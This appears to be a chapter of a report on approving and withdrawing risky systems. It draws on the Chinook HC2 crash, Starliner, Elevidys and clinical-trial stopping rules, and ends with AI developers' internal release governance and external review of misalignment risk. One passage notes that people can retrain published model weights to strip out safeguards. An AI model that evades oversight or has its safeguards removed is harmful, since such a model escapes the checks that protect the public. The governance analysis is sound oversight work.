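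The agency can also refuse. Choudhury, in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*, reported that the companies withdrew their application for a lung cancer drug in September 2026 after the FDA found their mid-stage data insufficient. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had almost finished enrolling patients in a larger trial, and a conditional release is worth less when better evidence is already being collected.

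### The parts of a conditional release

A conditional release is safer than a full one only if someone can notice the danger and stop the system in time. The release threshold from the previous section shows how much this is worth. Suppose again that releasing an unsafe system does harm *H* = 100 and holding back a safe one costs *D* = 1. Let *s* be the chance that monitoring and withdrawal both work, and *h* the harm done before they do. The expected harm from an unsafe system is then

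*sh* + (1 − *s*)*H*.

If *s* is 90% and *h* is 5, this comes to 14.5, and the threshold rises from 1% to 1/15.5, or about 6.5%. The system in that example had a 6.3% chance of being unsafe after 5,000 clean trials, so the signatory could narrowly justify a conditional release but not a full one. If withdrawal works only half the time, the threshold falls to 1.9% and a conditional release is not justified either. An organisation that has never tested its means of withdrawal doesn't know which threshold applies.

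The release decision should first state the gap in the evidence as a question that a test could answer. "Further testing planned" is too vague because it does not define what would complete the testing. If a test has already failed, the decision should also record the failure, because the authority is then accepting a known danger. Britain has a separate clearance for accepting a known danger, and the Aduhelm approval blurred the difference between missing evidence and a failed test.

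Limits on scope should keep people away from the gaps in the evidence. Excluding untested conditions, or serving only the people with the most to gain, helps more than just selling to fewer people, which makes a recall easier but doesn't change the threshold for release because it reduces harm and benefit in the same proportion. The people bound by a limit must also be able to tell when they are about to cross it. For example, a pilot can't keep to a limit on stress in a wing spar if no instrument displays that stress.

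A conditional release needs someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, a deadline and funding. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the US, had planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. A company in that position cannot easily begin its trials before release, and if the sale falls through, nobody can pay for them.

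Monitoring must be able to detect the specific harm people are worried about. If one garden gate in 100,000 injures someone each year, a firm that sells 200 gates can expect to wait 500 years for the first injury. A year without injuries is therefore almost no evidence that the gates are safe, so the firm needs to monitor an earlier sign of trouble, such as how hard the gates close. Users should also know what safety evidence is missing. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that FDA guidance requires the labels of accelerated-approval drugs to describe any uncertainty about their benefits.

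Finally, the release should end by itself unless someone renews it, and the organisation should have practised withdrawing the system.

### A release decision for the garden gate

Suppose the gate firm has now tested its gate outdoors down to 5 °C but not in frost, and wants to start selling in spring. A suitable decision could fit on one page:

> Release of the motorised gate, 1 April
>
> We release the gate to at most 200 homes within 50 kilometres of the workshop. We do not know how hard it presses on an obstacle in frost. A thermostat therefore disconnects the motor below 5 °C, and the owner must then move the gate by hand.
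>
> Helen Marsh, our test engineer, will measure the force at 0, −5 and −15 °C by 30 September. We have paid for the cold chamber.
>
> A gauge in each gatepost records the force of every closing. A reading above 350 newtons switches off that gate, and Marsh inspects it within two days. Two such readings on different gates halt all sales and switch off every gate.
>
> This release ends on 31 October. On that date a clock in each gate disconnects the motor unless we have sent a renewal code. Any owner, fitter or employee may switch off a gate they believe is dangerous. After a general halt, only I may approve a restart.
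>
> On 20 March we sent the switch-off command to 12 trial gates, and 11 obeyed. The twelfth had no phone signal, so we added the clocks. On 27 March we blocked the signal to all 12, and every clock worked.
>
> I have read the test results and accept the remaining risk within these limits, including the risk to a child lying below the contact strip.
>
> Managing director

The alarm is set at 350 newtons, below the standard's limit, so a worsening fault may show up before a gate becomes dangerous. The trial on 20 March was also worth doing, because a recall that relied on a phone signal would have missed some gates.

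The decision could still be wrong. A hinge in permanent shade may freeze while the thermostat on a sunny post reads 6 °C, and the gatepost gauge may not measure the force on a child in the middle of the opening. Someone outside the project should look for such mistakes before the director signs. If Marsh then measures 430 newtons in the cold chamber, the firm will have the missing evidence but no grounds to remove the thermostat.

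### Why more people should be able to stop than to start

It makes sense to require several approvals to start a system but only one objection to pause it, because a missed danger may kill people, while a needless pause delays the work by a few days. The people who notice trouble first are also often junior or outside the organisation, such as a fitter who sees a bent hinge or a nurse who sees an unusual dose.

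Suppose five people can observe a system, and each has a 40% chance of recognising a danger if there is one. An unsafe system keeps running 60% of the time if only one of them may stop it, but only 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if any of them may and they judge independently. If each person wrongly stops a safe system 2% of the time, letting any of them stop it raises the chance of a needless pause from 2% to about 10%. If the system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and the loss is 100 from letting an unsafe system run and 1 from a needless pause, the expected loss still falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The advantage shrinks if all five watch the same screen, because they will miss the same things.

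Doctors can already stop prescribing a drug the day after they read about a failed trial, without waiting for the regulator to finish its procedure. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reported on drugs that lost approval for one cancer but stayed on sale for another purpose. Their use fell after a negative confirmatory trial.

Stopping a release can also hurt people. The FDA demanded that Sarepta halt shipments of Elevidys, another of the company's treatments for muscle-wasting disease, after several patients who received it died of acute liver failure. The agency acted outside its published withdrawal process, and parents campaigned to get the treatment back. The FDA then allowed it again for patients who could still walk. The deaths were a serious reason to pause, but without an agreed procedure nobody knew how long the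 pause would last or what evidence would end it.

If someone stops a released system, the pause should have a deadline for review, perhaps 48 hours, and the release authority should have to approve any restart. The person who stopped the system shouldn't have to prove that it is dangerous, the burden Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. For some systems, "stop" also needs a careful definition. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient, so a hospital might stop connecting new patients while it moves existing ones to other machines.

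### How a temporary release becomes permanent

A conditional release might do 2 units more harm than good every six months, while withdrawing it would do 20 units of harm at once through refunds and disruption. At every six-month review, an extension then appears to do a tenth as much harm as withdrawal. After ten extensions, or five years, the accumulated harm has reached 20 units, but the eleventh extension still appears less harmful than withdrawal. Each decision seems reasonable on its own, although nobody would have agreed at the start to run the system for more than five years on this evidence.

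Withdrawal gets harder with time, as users throw away their old equipment and staff forget how to work without the new system. Reviewers also begin to count years without reported harm as evidence of safety, even if the monitoring could never have detected it.

New uncertainty can produce the same result without anyone intending it. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a liver drug, in 2016. In 2024 a confirmatory trial failed to show that the drug helped patients, though a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial did. Some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. It did not ask the company to withdraw the drug until 2025, after finding further safety problems. Kaltenboeck and colleagues consider it an open question whether the drug should have stayed available, since withdrawing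 it because of mixed results could have deprived patients of a useful treatment.

Annual reviews don't limit how long a conditional release lasts if the reviewers can always extend it by another year. The British five-year limit is better because a team that wants longer has to ask the regulator, which doesn't need the aircraft. Any organisation can do something similar by sending the request for a second extension to a more senior signer, who sees how much of the promised work has been done since the first. If the owner has made no progress, the scope of the release should shrink. The reviewers should also compare withdrawal with keeping the system in use for as long as they expect it to stay, not just for the next six months.

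### Releases that cannot be withdrawn

Some releases cannot be undone. Halting shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy, protects only patients who have not yet received it. Published AI model weights are the clearest case, because anyone who downloads them can copy them, run them privately and pass them on. The developer cannot make the copies expire, repair them or monitor their use. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence may forbid dangerous uses, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

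In the calculation above, *s* is then zero and the threshold falls back from 6.5% to 1%. With the same assumptions about the system, the signatory would need about 24,000 clean trials to release it irrevocably, compared with about 4,800 to release it conditionally. The numbers depend on the example, but an irreversible release always needs stronger evidence than one that somebody can reliably stop.

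Releasing a model's weights also requires different evidence from hosting the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test it together with its filters and account bans, because users will encounter them together. Before publishing the weights, the developer should test what skilled people can do after removing the safeguards and retraining the model on dangerous material. The results should show a wide safety margin, since copies of the weights will still exist when attackers have better tools.

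Supporters of open weights can reply that permanence is part of the benefit. A hospital that builds its software on a downloaded model doesn't lose it when the developer raises prices or closes down, and independent researchers can examine the model in ways that a company might not allow. Publication also adds less danger if equally capable models are already available to download. These are good reasons to use a larger *D* or a smaller *H*, but the developer needs to show that the available models are as capable at the dangerous task.

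A developer can also offer the model through its own servers first, either to everyone or only to selected users, as with the restricted releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Several months of real use can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, while the developer can still switch the model off. But this use is weak evidence of what people will do with the weights, because the users had to work within the developer's safeguards and knew the developer could be watching.

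## Handling findings and objections that conflict with release

A conditional release suits a system whose evidence is missing. But sometimes the people appointed to check a system have examined it and advise against release, while the people who need it want to go ahead. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) released its Chinook HC2 helicopter in these circumstances in 1993, and in late 2026 the families of 29 people who died in one were still campaigning for an inquiry into that decision.

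### The Chinook HC2

The HC2 was an upgrade of an older transport helicopter. Its new engine-control system, FADEC (full authority digital electronic control), used software to regulate the fuel supply to both engines. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an independent inquiry for the government, traced how the aircraft was approved. Testers at Boscombe Down, the Ministry of Defence's test establishment, reported to a project team, which built the safety case and made its own recommendation to a senior procurement official, the Controller Aircraft. After the Controller had issued a release, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff had to authorise the squadrons to fly.

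In 1993 the testers could not support the release, partly because they could not verify the FADEC software or predict its performance. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*, an outside contractor had examined less than 20% of the code, found 485 anomalies and abandoned the assessment. Nobody could say how many of these anomalies, if any, were dangerous. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) quotes Boscombe Down documents that put the testing at less than 100 hours in practice and call this "five orders of magnitude too small". Making up the difference would take about 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years on a single rig, so more testing was unrealistic and only software that could be checked would meet the objection.

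The testers also advised how to reduce the risk if the RAF flew the aircraft anyway. Before each flight, crews should make extra checks of the system that stops an engine from running too fast. They should limit the helicopter's weight to 18 tonnes so that it could land on one engine, avoid cloud or fog when the temperature was below 4 °C, and land as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely. The testers warned that the "Engine Fail" light could come on falsely and would then probably go out after 12 seconds, during which a Chinook flying at 150 knots covers more than 900 metres.

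Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft, issued an interim release on 9 November 1993 that made these recommendations compulsory. Sir Anthony Bagnall, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, soon issued a release to service with essentially the same restrictions. Both officials adopted the testers' limits but not their conclusion. The limits helped pilots respond to a fault they had noticed, but did nothing to verify the software. Both engines also depended on the same software, so a weight limit that allowed for the loss of one engine gave less protection against a fault that affected both.

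The RAF had strong reasons not to wait. The older Chinooks were unreliable and in short supply, and in Northern Ireland the army had moved most of its troops by helicopter since a terrorist attack on a bus in 1988. Fewer helicopters might have put soldiers back on the roads. That argument could have justified accepting the risk. Instead, according to Computer Weekly's *What was the 'dangerous' flaw in safety-critical Chinook system?*, officials told Members of Parliament that FADEC caused only "nuisance" faults, and the ministry did not classify it as safety-critical.

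### What remains disputed about the crash

On 2 June 1994, Chinook HC2 ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, in an area of low cloud. It was carrying 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence services and a crew of four, all of whom died. The helicopter had reached its detachment two days earlier.

The RAF's board of inquiry thought the pilots had most probably chosen too shallow a climb to clear the hill, but it made no finding of negligence. Two senior officers who reviewed its report then found both pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, negligent "to a gross degree". RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Philip and his colleagues concluded in 2011 that the officers had misapplied this standard, and recommended that the government set the finding aside and consider apologising.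 The government accepted that the finding could not stand.

The 2011 review did not determine the cause. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The accident investigator Tony Cable found signs that both engines were working normally at the time, which counts against an engine failure. He found no malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter, but he could not confirm that the aircraft had been serviceable before it struck the hill. A House of Lords committee had concluded in 2002 that an engine surge linked to FADEC could not be ruled out, according to Computer Weekly's *Victory! Lords confirm CW stand*.

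The officials who released the aircraft and the officers who blamed the pilots each treated missing evidence in the way that suited their decision. In 1993 no one had proven the software dangerous, and officials released the aircraft. In 1995 no one had proven a fault in the wreckage, and officers counted that against the two pilots, who could not answer. Whether the release was justified is a separate question from what caused the crash. Pilot error would not verify the software, and the engines may have worked perfectly that evening even if the release was unjustified.

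The families' group, the Chinook Justice Campaign, filed a claim for judicial review in September 2025 to force a new investigation. West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Sir Liam Fox, the former defence secretary who had commissioned the 2011 review, said the ministry might have misled him and the reviewers about the aircraft's airworthiness. On 14 July the High Court refused to let the claim proceed because the families had brought it too late, but it did not rule on the merits of their evidence, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*. The article adds that the families planned to go to the European Court of Human Rights and that two members of the 2011 panel supported a further investigation.

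According to West Coast Today's *'Meet us and listen'* (2026), the judgment also mentioned a message of 2 June 1994 in which Boscombe Down strongly advised against flying the HC2. The testers suspended their own trial flights that month, but the squadrons could continue flying under the existing release. By 10 July 2026 the ministry had recalled about 280 files from its archive. The families had asked 225 questions, and the Defence Secretary was due to give Parliament answers to 20 of them by the end of September. In *Join The Campaign Today*, the Chinook Justice Campaign objects that the ministry's own report, planned for the autumn, will not be independent.

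In a memo of 30 September 1993, the ministry's testers called the software's reliance on an undocumented feature of an Intel processor "positively dangerous". Campaigners often repeat the phrase as if it described the aircraft. The objection was narrower than that but still serious, and a written reply at the time would have shown whether anyone had an answer.

### Agreeing beforehand what would stop a trial

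Drug researchers plan for unwelcome findings before the first patient joins a trial. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician, looks at the results while the trial is running. Its members can see how many patients have died in each group, but the treating doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency that pays for the trial) normally cannot. The committee may recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor makes the decision.

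A trial of heart drugs shows why somebody needs to look at the results early. In the 1980s doctors gave many survivors of heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption. In April 1989, on its monitoring board's advice, the trial stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The drugs were killing some patients, and the trial would have continued giving them without the early look.

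But frequent looks also create false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers use a test that would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. If they look twice during the trial and stop as soon as a result passes the test, the false-alarm rate rises to about 8%. With five equally spaced looks it is about 14%, and with ten about 19%. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

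Statisticians set a stricter limit for each look, so that the whole series has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same limit at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method makes it very hard to stop early and keeps the limit at the last look close to that of an ordinary test.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
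| Second | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Third | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| Fourth | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| False-alarm rate over all five | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The researchers must choose the method before they see any results. Otherwise a sponsor could choose Pocock's limit after a promising second look, or O'Brien and Fleming's after a promising fifth. Committees treat the limits as guidance because no statistical rule can cover every problem, such as an unexpected side effect in a few patients.

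If a builder keeps retesting a system until it passes, an unsafe system is more likely to be released. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing a test, and each attempt is independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A release authority who sees only the successful attempt will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Builders should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and report them all. A committee with no stake in the product can also read the results before anyone can explain them away.

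The numerical limits transfer less well. They are designed for one outcome that researchers count repeatedly in comparable groups of patients. Boscombe Down complained that nobody could check the code, and repeated reviews would not turn that problem into a percentage. The O'Brien–Fleming limits would also handle the first warning of danger poorly, because they guard against declaring a benefit too soon. A release authority who demanded evidence that strong before reacting to a fault would miss many real faults. For the same reason, trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

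Hiding a safety finding from the person who signs a release only leaves that person less informed, whereas keeping interim results from a clinical trial's doctors stops them from changing how they treat patients.

### NASA's formal dissent, step by step

NASA's formal dissent gives engineers a way to challenge a decision even if no statistical limit applies. The procedure is in the agency's requirements for managing spaceflight projects, and it works as follows:

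1. Someone who disagrees with a decision can come to accept it, can disagree but fully support it, or can file a formal dissent. The dissenter alone judges whether the matter is important enough for senior managers to review.
2. If there is time, both sides write one document together. It lists the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely consequences, and what each side recommends.
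3. A representative of each view approves the document. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice.
4. In an emergency the two sides can present the same information aloud, with all the affected organisations represented. They must notify the higher level beforehand and complete the paperwork afterwards.
5. The senior manager decides and records the decision. The dissenter and the notified managers receive it, and it becomes part of the project's permanent record.
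6. A dissenter who is dissatisfied with the process or the outcome may appeal, if necessary all the way to the Administrator.

To write the joint document, opponents have to agree on what they know, and they often find that their dispute rests on a missing chart or an untested assumption. Because the procedure informs two levels of management of the objection, a manager cannot treat it as settled locally, as managers did before the Challenger launch.

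The procedure also has weaknesses. It calls for a timely review but sets no deadline, and work may continue in the meantime. It also depends on a named person being willing to challenge colleagues they may have to work with for the next ten years. An engineer who expects to be refused, and penalized for asking, will choose to disagree but support the decision.

### Starliner comes home empty

In August 2024 NASA had to decide whether Boeing's Starliner could bring its two astronauts home from the space station. Five of the capsule's thrusters had shut down during the approach in June, and helium was leaking from the propulsion system. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal in the thrusters swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe enough to carry the crew. Many NASA engineers doubted that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave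 during the return.

On 24 August, after about eleven weeks of tests and meetings, NASA's senior managers held a formal review. The agency's organisations unanimously recommended that Starliner return without its crew, and Bill Nelson, then the Administrator, announced the decision that day. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, said the thruster predictions were too uncertain. The decision put the burden of proof back on those who wanted to carry a crew.

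Starliner landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later. That is weak evidence against the decision, because a capsule with a 1 in 20 chance of killing its crew would land safely 19 times out of 20. NASA also had an unusually good alternative, which a crew running out of oxygen would not have had. The astronauts could live on the station until another company's capsule arrived with two empty seats. Waiting disrupted their lives and the station's schedule, but it meant they did not have to rely on Starliner's thrusters to get home.

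The technical dispute ended with a good result, but NASA's 2026 investigation found that arguments about how to bring the crew home had deteriorated into unprofessional conduct while the astronauts were still in orbit. People told the investigators about shouting in meetings, and some felt that colleagues dismissed views that did not fit the outcome those colleagues wanted. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, said that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced decisions more than it should have.

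The investigation also found that NASA and Boeing had not traced earlier thruster problems to their root causes. Thrusters had failed on Starliner's uncrewed test flight in 2022, two years before it carried people. Arguing about the failures then would have been easier and calmer. Once the capsule had docked with a crew, each possible answer threatened either two lives or a multibillion-dollar program, and the people in the meetings had often already defended the decision to launch. NASA still reached a cautious decision, but it had eleven weeks and a spare spacecraft, which an agency can't count on having.

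### An official overrules the reviewers

In June 2023 Peter Marks, who directed the part of the FDA that regulates gene therapies, overruled his scientific reviewers and granted accelerated approval to Elevidys for boys aged four and five who could still walk. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. The treatment gives the body a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. The reviewers doubted that the amount of this shortened protein could predict how well a boy would move. Marks thought it was reasonably likely to, given how the disease works, and believed that young patients would lose muscle they could not regain if they had to wait.

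The larger trial's results came out that October. After a year, treated boys scored an average of 0.65 points more than boys given a placebo on a 34-point scale of movement. A difference that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.24), so the trial missed its main goal. The treated boys did somewhat better on secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor.

The company, Sarepta, asked the FDA to widen the approval anyway. The review teams and two senior officials opposed this, but Marks overruled them in June 2024. He granted full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. In his written explanation, he relied on the secondary measures and the evidence as a whole, and stressed the severity of the disease and the lack of good alternatives. The reviewers answered that when a trial misses its main goal,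 favourable secondary results are a reason for another trial. They had good statistical grounds, because searching through several outcomes after the main one has failed raises the chance of a false positive.

In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That November, seven months after Marks left the FDA, the agency withdrew its approval for patients who cannot walk and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver damage.

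The reviewers' main objection was that the evidence of benefit was weak, and doctors already knew that the treatment could injure the liver, so the deaths do not prove that the reviewers were right about everything. Elevidys may also have some effect despite the missed goal. But patients have less reason to accept a risk of death when the benefits are uncertain, and the FDA eventually withdrew the treatment from the patients for whom the evidence was weakest. Marks was open about his reasons, which lets outsiders criticise them. It would have been better if someone else had made the second decision, because refusing the wider approval in 2024 would have cast doubt on the approval he had granted a year before.

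### A rule for conflicting findings

These cases suggest a rule. If a qualified person reports that a system is not safe enough, or that nobody can tell whether it is, the release authority pauses the release for a short, fixed time. Someone with the relevant knowledge answers the objection in writing. A person who is not already committed to the release then decides whether it goes ahead, and the people exposed to the risk learn about the objection and the answer.

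| Case | Pause | Answer to the objection | Who decided | What exposed people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook HC2, 1993 | None that resolved the doubts about the software | The testers' limits, but no verified software | A procurement official, then the RAF officer who sponsored its aircraft | Pilots received the limits; families dispute what else officials knew |
| Starliner, 2024 | About eleven weeks | New tests and a formal review | NASA's leaders, above the program but with an interest in its success | NASA kept the astronauts informed |
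| Elevidys, 2024 | None beyond the normal review | Published reasons | The official who had granted the first approval | Families and doctors could read the reasons and the missed goal |

Under the rule, a defence minister could still have decided to fly the Chinook after comparing the doubtful software with the danger of moving soldiers by road. But the minister would have had to put that reasoning in writing, and might have limited the helicopter to flights where the alternative was more dangerous. A flight to a conference in Scotland would have been hard to justify on those grounds. The families, who were left with 225 questions, would also have had a written record of the decision.

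Finding a decider who is not already committed to the project is the hardest part, since anyone senior enough has usually supported it at some point. Sending the dispute upwards is not enough either. When a senior FDA official overruled reviewers to approve Sarepta's earlier drug, Exondys 51, in 2016, one of the reviewers, Ellis Unger, appealed to the agency's commissioner, Robert Califf. After an internal board examined the dispute, Califf deferred to the official's judgement. An appeal of this kind checks whether the process was fair, but nobody new assesses the evidence. An organisation could name a decider from another division before any dispute arises, or ask an outsider to write an opinion that the decider must publish if they reject it.

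Managers may fear that disclosure will frighten people. Days after the Mull of Kintyre crash, an RAF officer complained in a draft memo that Boscombe Down's attitude "does nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft", according to Campaign4Change, a journalist's blog. The officer was probably right about the effect, but confidence is useful only if it is justified. Passengers could use a short statement saying that the testers have not approved the engine software, why the RAF is flying the aircraft anyway, and what other transport is available. Full technical reports would not help most of them. Military secrecy might sometimes rule out even the short statement, in which case someone independent should read the objection on the passengers' behalf.

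Delaying a vaccine by a week in a fast-moving epidemic, or a repair to equipment that is already failing, may kill more people than the suspected fault. In such cases, the person deciding on the release should answer the objection within hours, verbally if necessary, and write down the reasons afterwards, as NASA's emergency procedure allows.

### Does the rule give every dissenter a veto?

A manager could object that the rule lets any engineer block a release. The RAF officer's draft memo made a similar complaint about Boscombe Down, contrasting its stance on the Chinook with the front line's efforts to bring the helicopter into service, as Campaign4Change reported. In 2000 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee instead criticized the ministry's process for accepting the helicopter, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook*. The complaint still has some merit, because an establishment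 that refuses a release and cannot describe any achievable evidence that would change its decision has in effect claimed a permanent veto. The Chinook's full release came only in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software.

Most objections will turn out to be wrong, even when engineers are careful. Suppose one system in 200 is unsafe at the point of release, and an engineer would object to 60% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. An objection then raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 0.5% to 2.9%, so the engineer is wrong 97% of the time. But if the maximum acceptable risk for release is 1%, as in the earlier example, the objection has moved the system from below the threshold to above it. A manager would therefore be making a mistake by ignoring an objection because the last 20 were false alarms.

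An objection from someone who objects to nearly everything provides much less information. If the engineer would object to 95% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, an objection barely raises the chance that the system is unsafe above 0.5%. The release authority should still reply, but the reply can be short.

The more people who can object, the more likely a safe release is to face an objection. If 20 people can object, and each would independently object to 10% of safe systems, 88% of safe releases will face at least one objection. Pausing separately for each one could delay a project for months. The release authority should therefore set a deadline for objections and answer them all during the same pause. A second pause should require new evidence, because otherwise a determined opponent could stop the project by repeating the same complaint.

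Each objector should also say what result would satisfy them. If no affordable test could produce that result, the decider needs to know at once, because the remaining options are to redesign the system, accept the unknown risk or cancel the project. Boscombe Down's testers could have asked for software that an independent team could check, and the ministry could have compared the cost of rewriting the software with the cost of keeping the older Chinooks in service.

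Under these conditions, a dissenter can delay a release by perhaps a week and require a senior person to sign an answer, but cannot decide the outcome. That person might still never answer, which would turn the delay into a veto that nobody has to defend. If the deadline passes without an answer, the dispute should go to the next level up, along with the name of the person who failed to decide.

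## Who approves the release of an AI model inside the company

Inside an AI company, the chief executive or someone the chief executive appointed usually settles objections to a release. The leading developers publish their approval rules in safety policies that they wrote themselves and can change. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon.

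### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, two people at the company, which makes the Claude models, share the final decision. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, which it prepares as follows:

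1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks outsiders it trusts.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board.

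The directors therefore normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it, but they receive the objections along with the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that staff disagreed about that rating. The fourth step should bring disputes of this kind to the board.

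Anthropic writes Risk Reports periodically rather than for each release, so they are closer to inspections than to launch approvals. They cover models that are already public and some that only the company uses. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, but the four steps apply only to Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the main safeguard is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties, approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions".

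The same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts against it, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than a junior safety manager, but also has far more to gain from the company's success.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for disagreements between the two signers. The second signature is a real approval only if that signer can block a release the chief executive supports; otherwise it is only advice. Even a real second approval adds much less protection if one signer tends to copy the other, as in the earlier example of two reviewers.

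Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one recipient is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member. This protects employees who believe the company broke its rules, but it is less useful to an engineer who thinks the officer followed every rule and still made a dangerous decision. The board will receive that engineer's comments on a Risk Report, but nobody has to answer them in writing, whereas a NASA manager must answer a formal dissent in writing.

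### When Anthropic's board must agree

The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. A company that relies on it is arguing that, even if its model is dangerous, competitors' models already expose people to much the same danger.

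Suppose a new model could help a criminal group plan an attack, and the safeguards against this are good but imperfect. If the report concludes that the remaining risk is low because the safeguards work, the two executives can approve the release alone. If it concludes that the risk is high but rival models offer the same help, the board and the Trust must agree, even though the model is identical. Executives who want a quick decision therefore have a reason to prefer the first conclusion, just as a military program manager has a reason to rate a hazard Medium instead of Serious.

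*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the February 2026 version, published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar incentive in the older policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval for any model above a certain capability level. The requirement would apply however executives argued their case, but someone would still have to judge whether a model had reached that level.

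That judgement can be uncertain. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. The company considers it met if AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

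On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A document dated 9 November said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though the company called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

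The difference could decide whether outsiders must review the next Risk Report. Anthropic must arrange a full external review if a report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed this threshold and the public version omits information essential for judging the risk. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own classification of the model, so it may not be met if only future models would cross the threshold.

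The second condition is better designed because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report leaves out too much, and the others cannot overrule them. Anthropic could apply the same rule to board approval, so that the directors or trustees could require it without waiting for the executives to admit that a decision depends on marginal risk. The Trust already has a related power. According to Anthropic's published version history, it gained the right in April 2026 to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

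External review can still come too late to affect a release. Anthropic has a week after the board and the Trust receive a report to send it to the reviewers, who are then asked to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive more than five weeks after the board received the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this.

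Recent reviews have taken longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared 67 days after Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators with that access could examine the evidence before a release decision if someone asks them in time.

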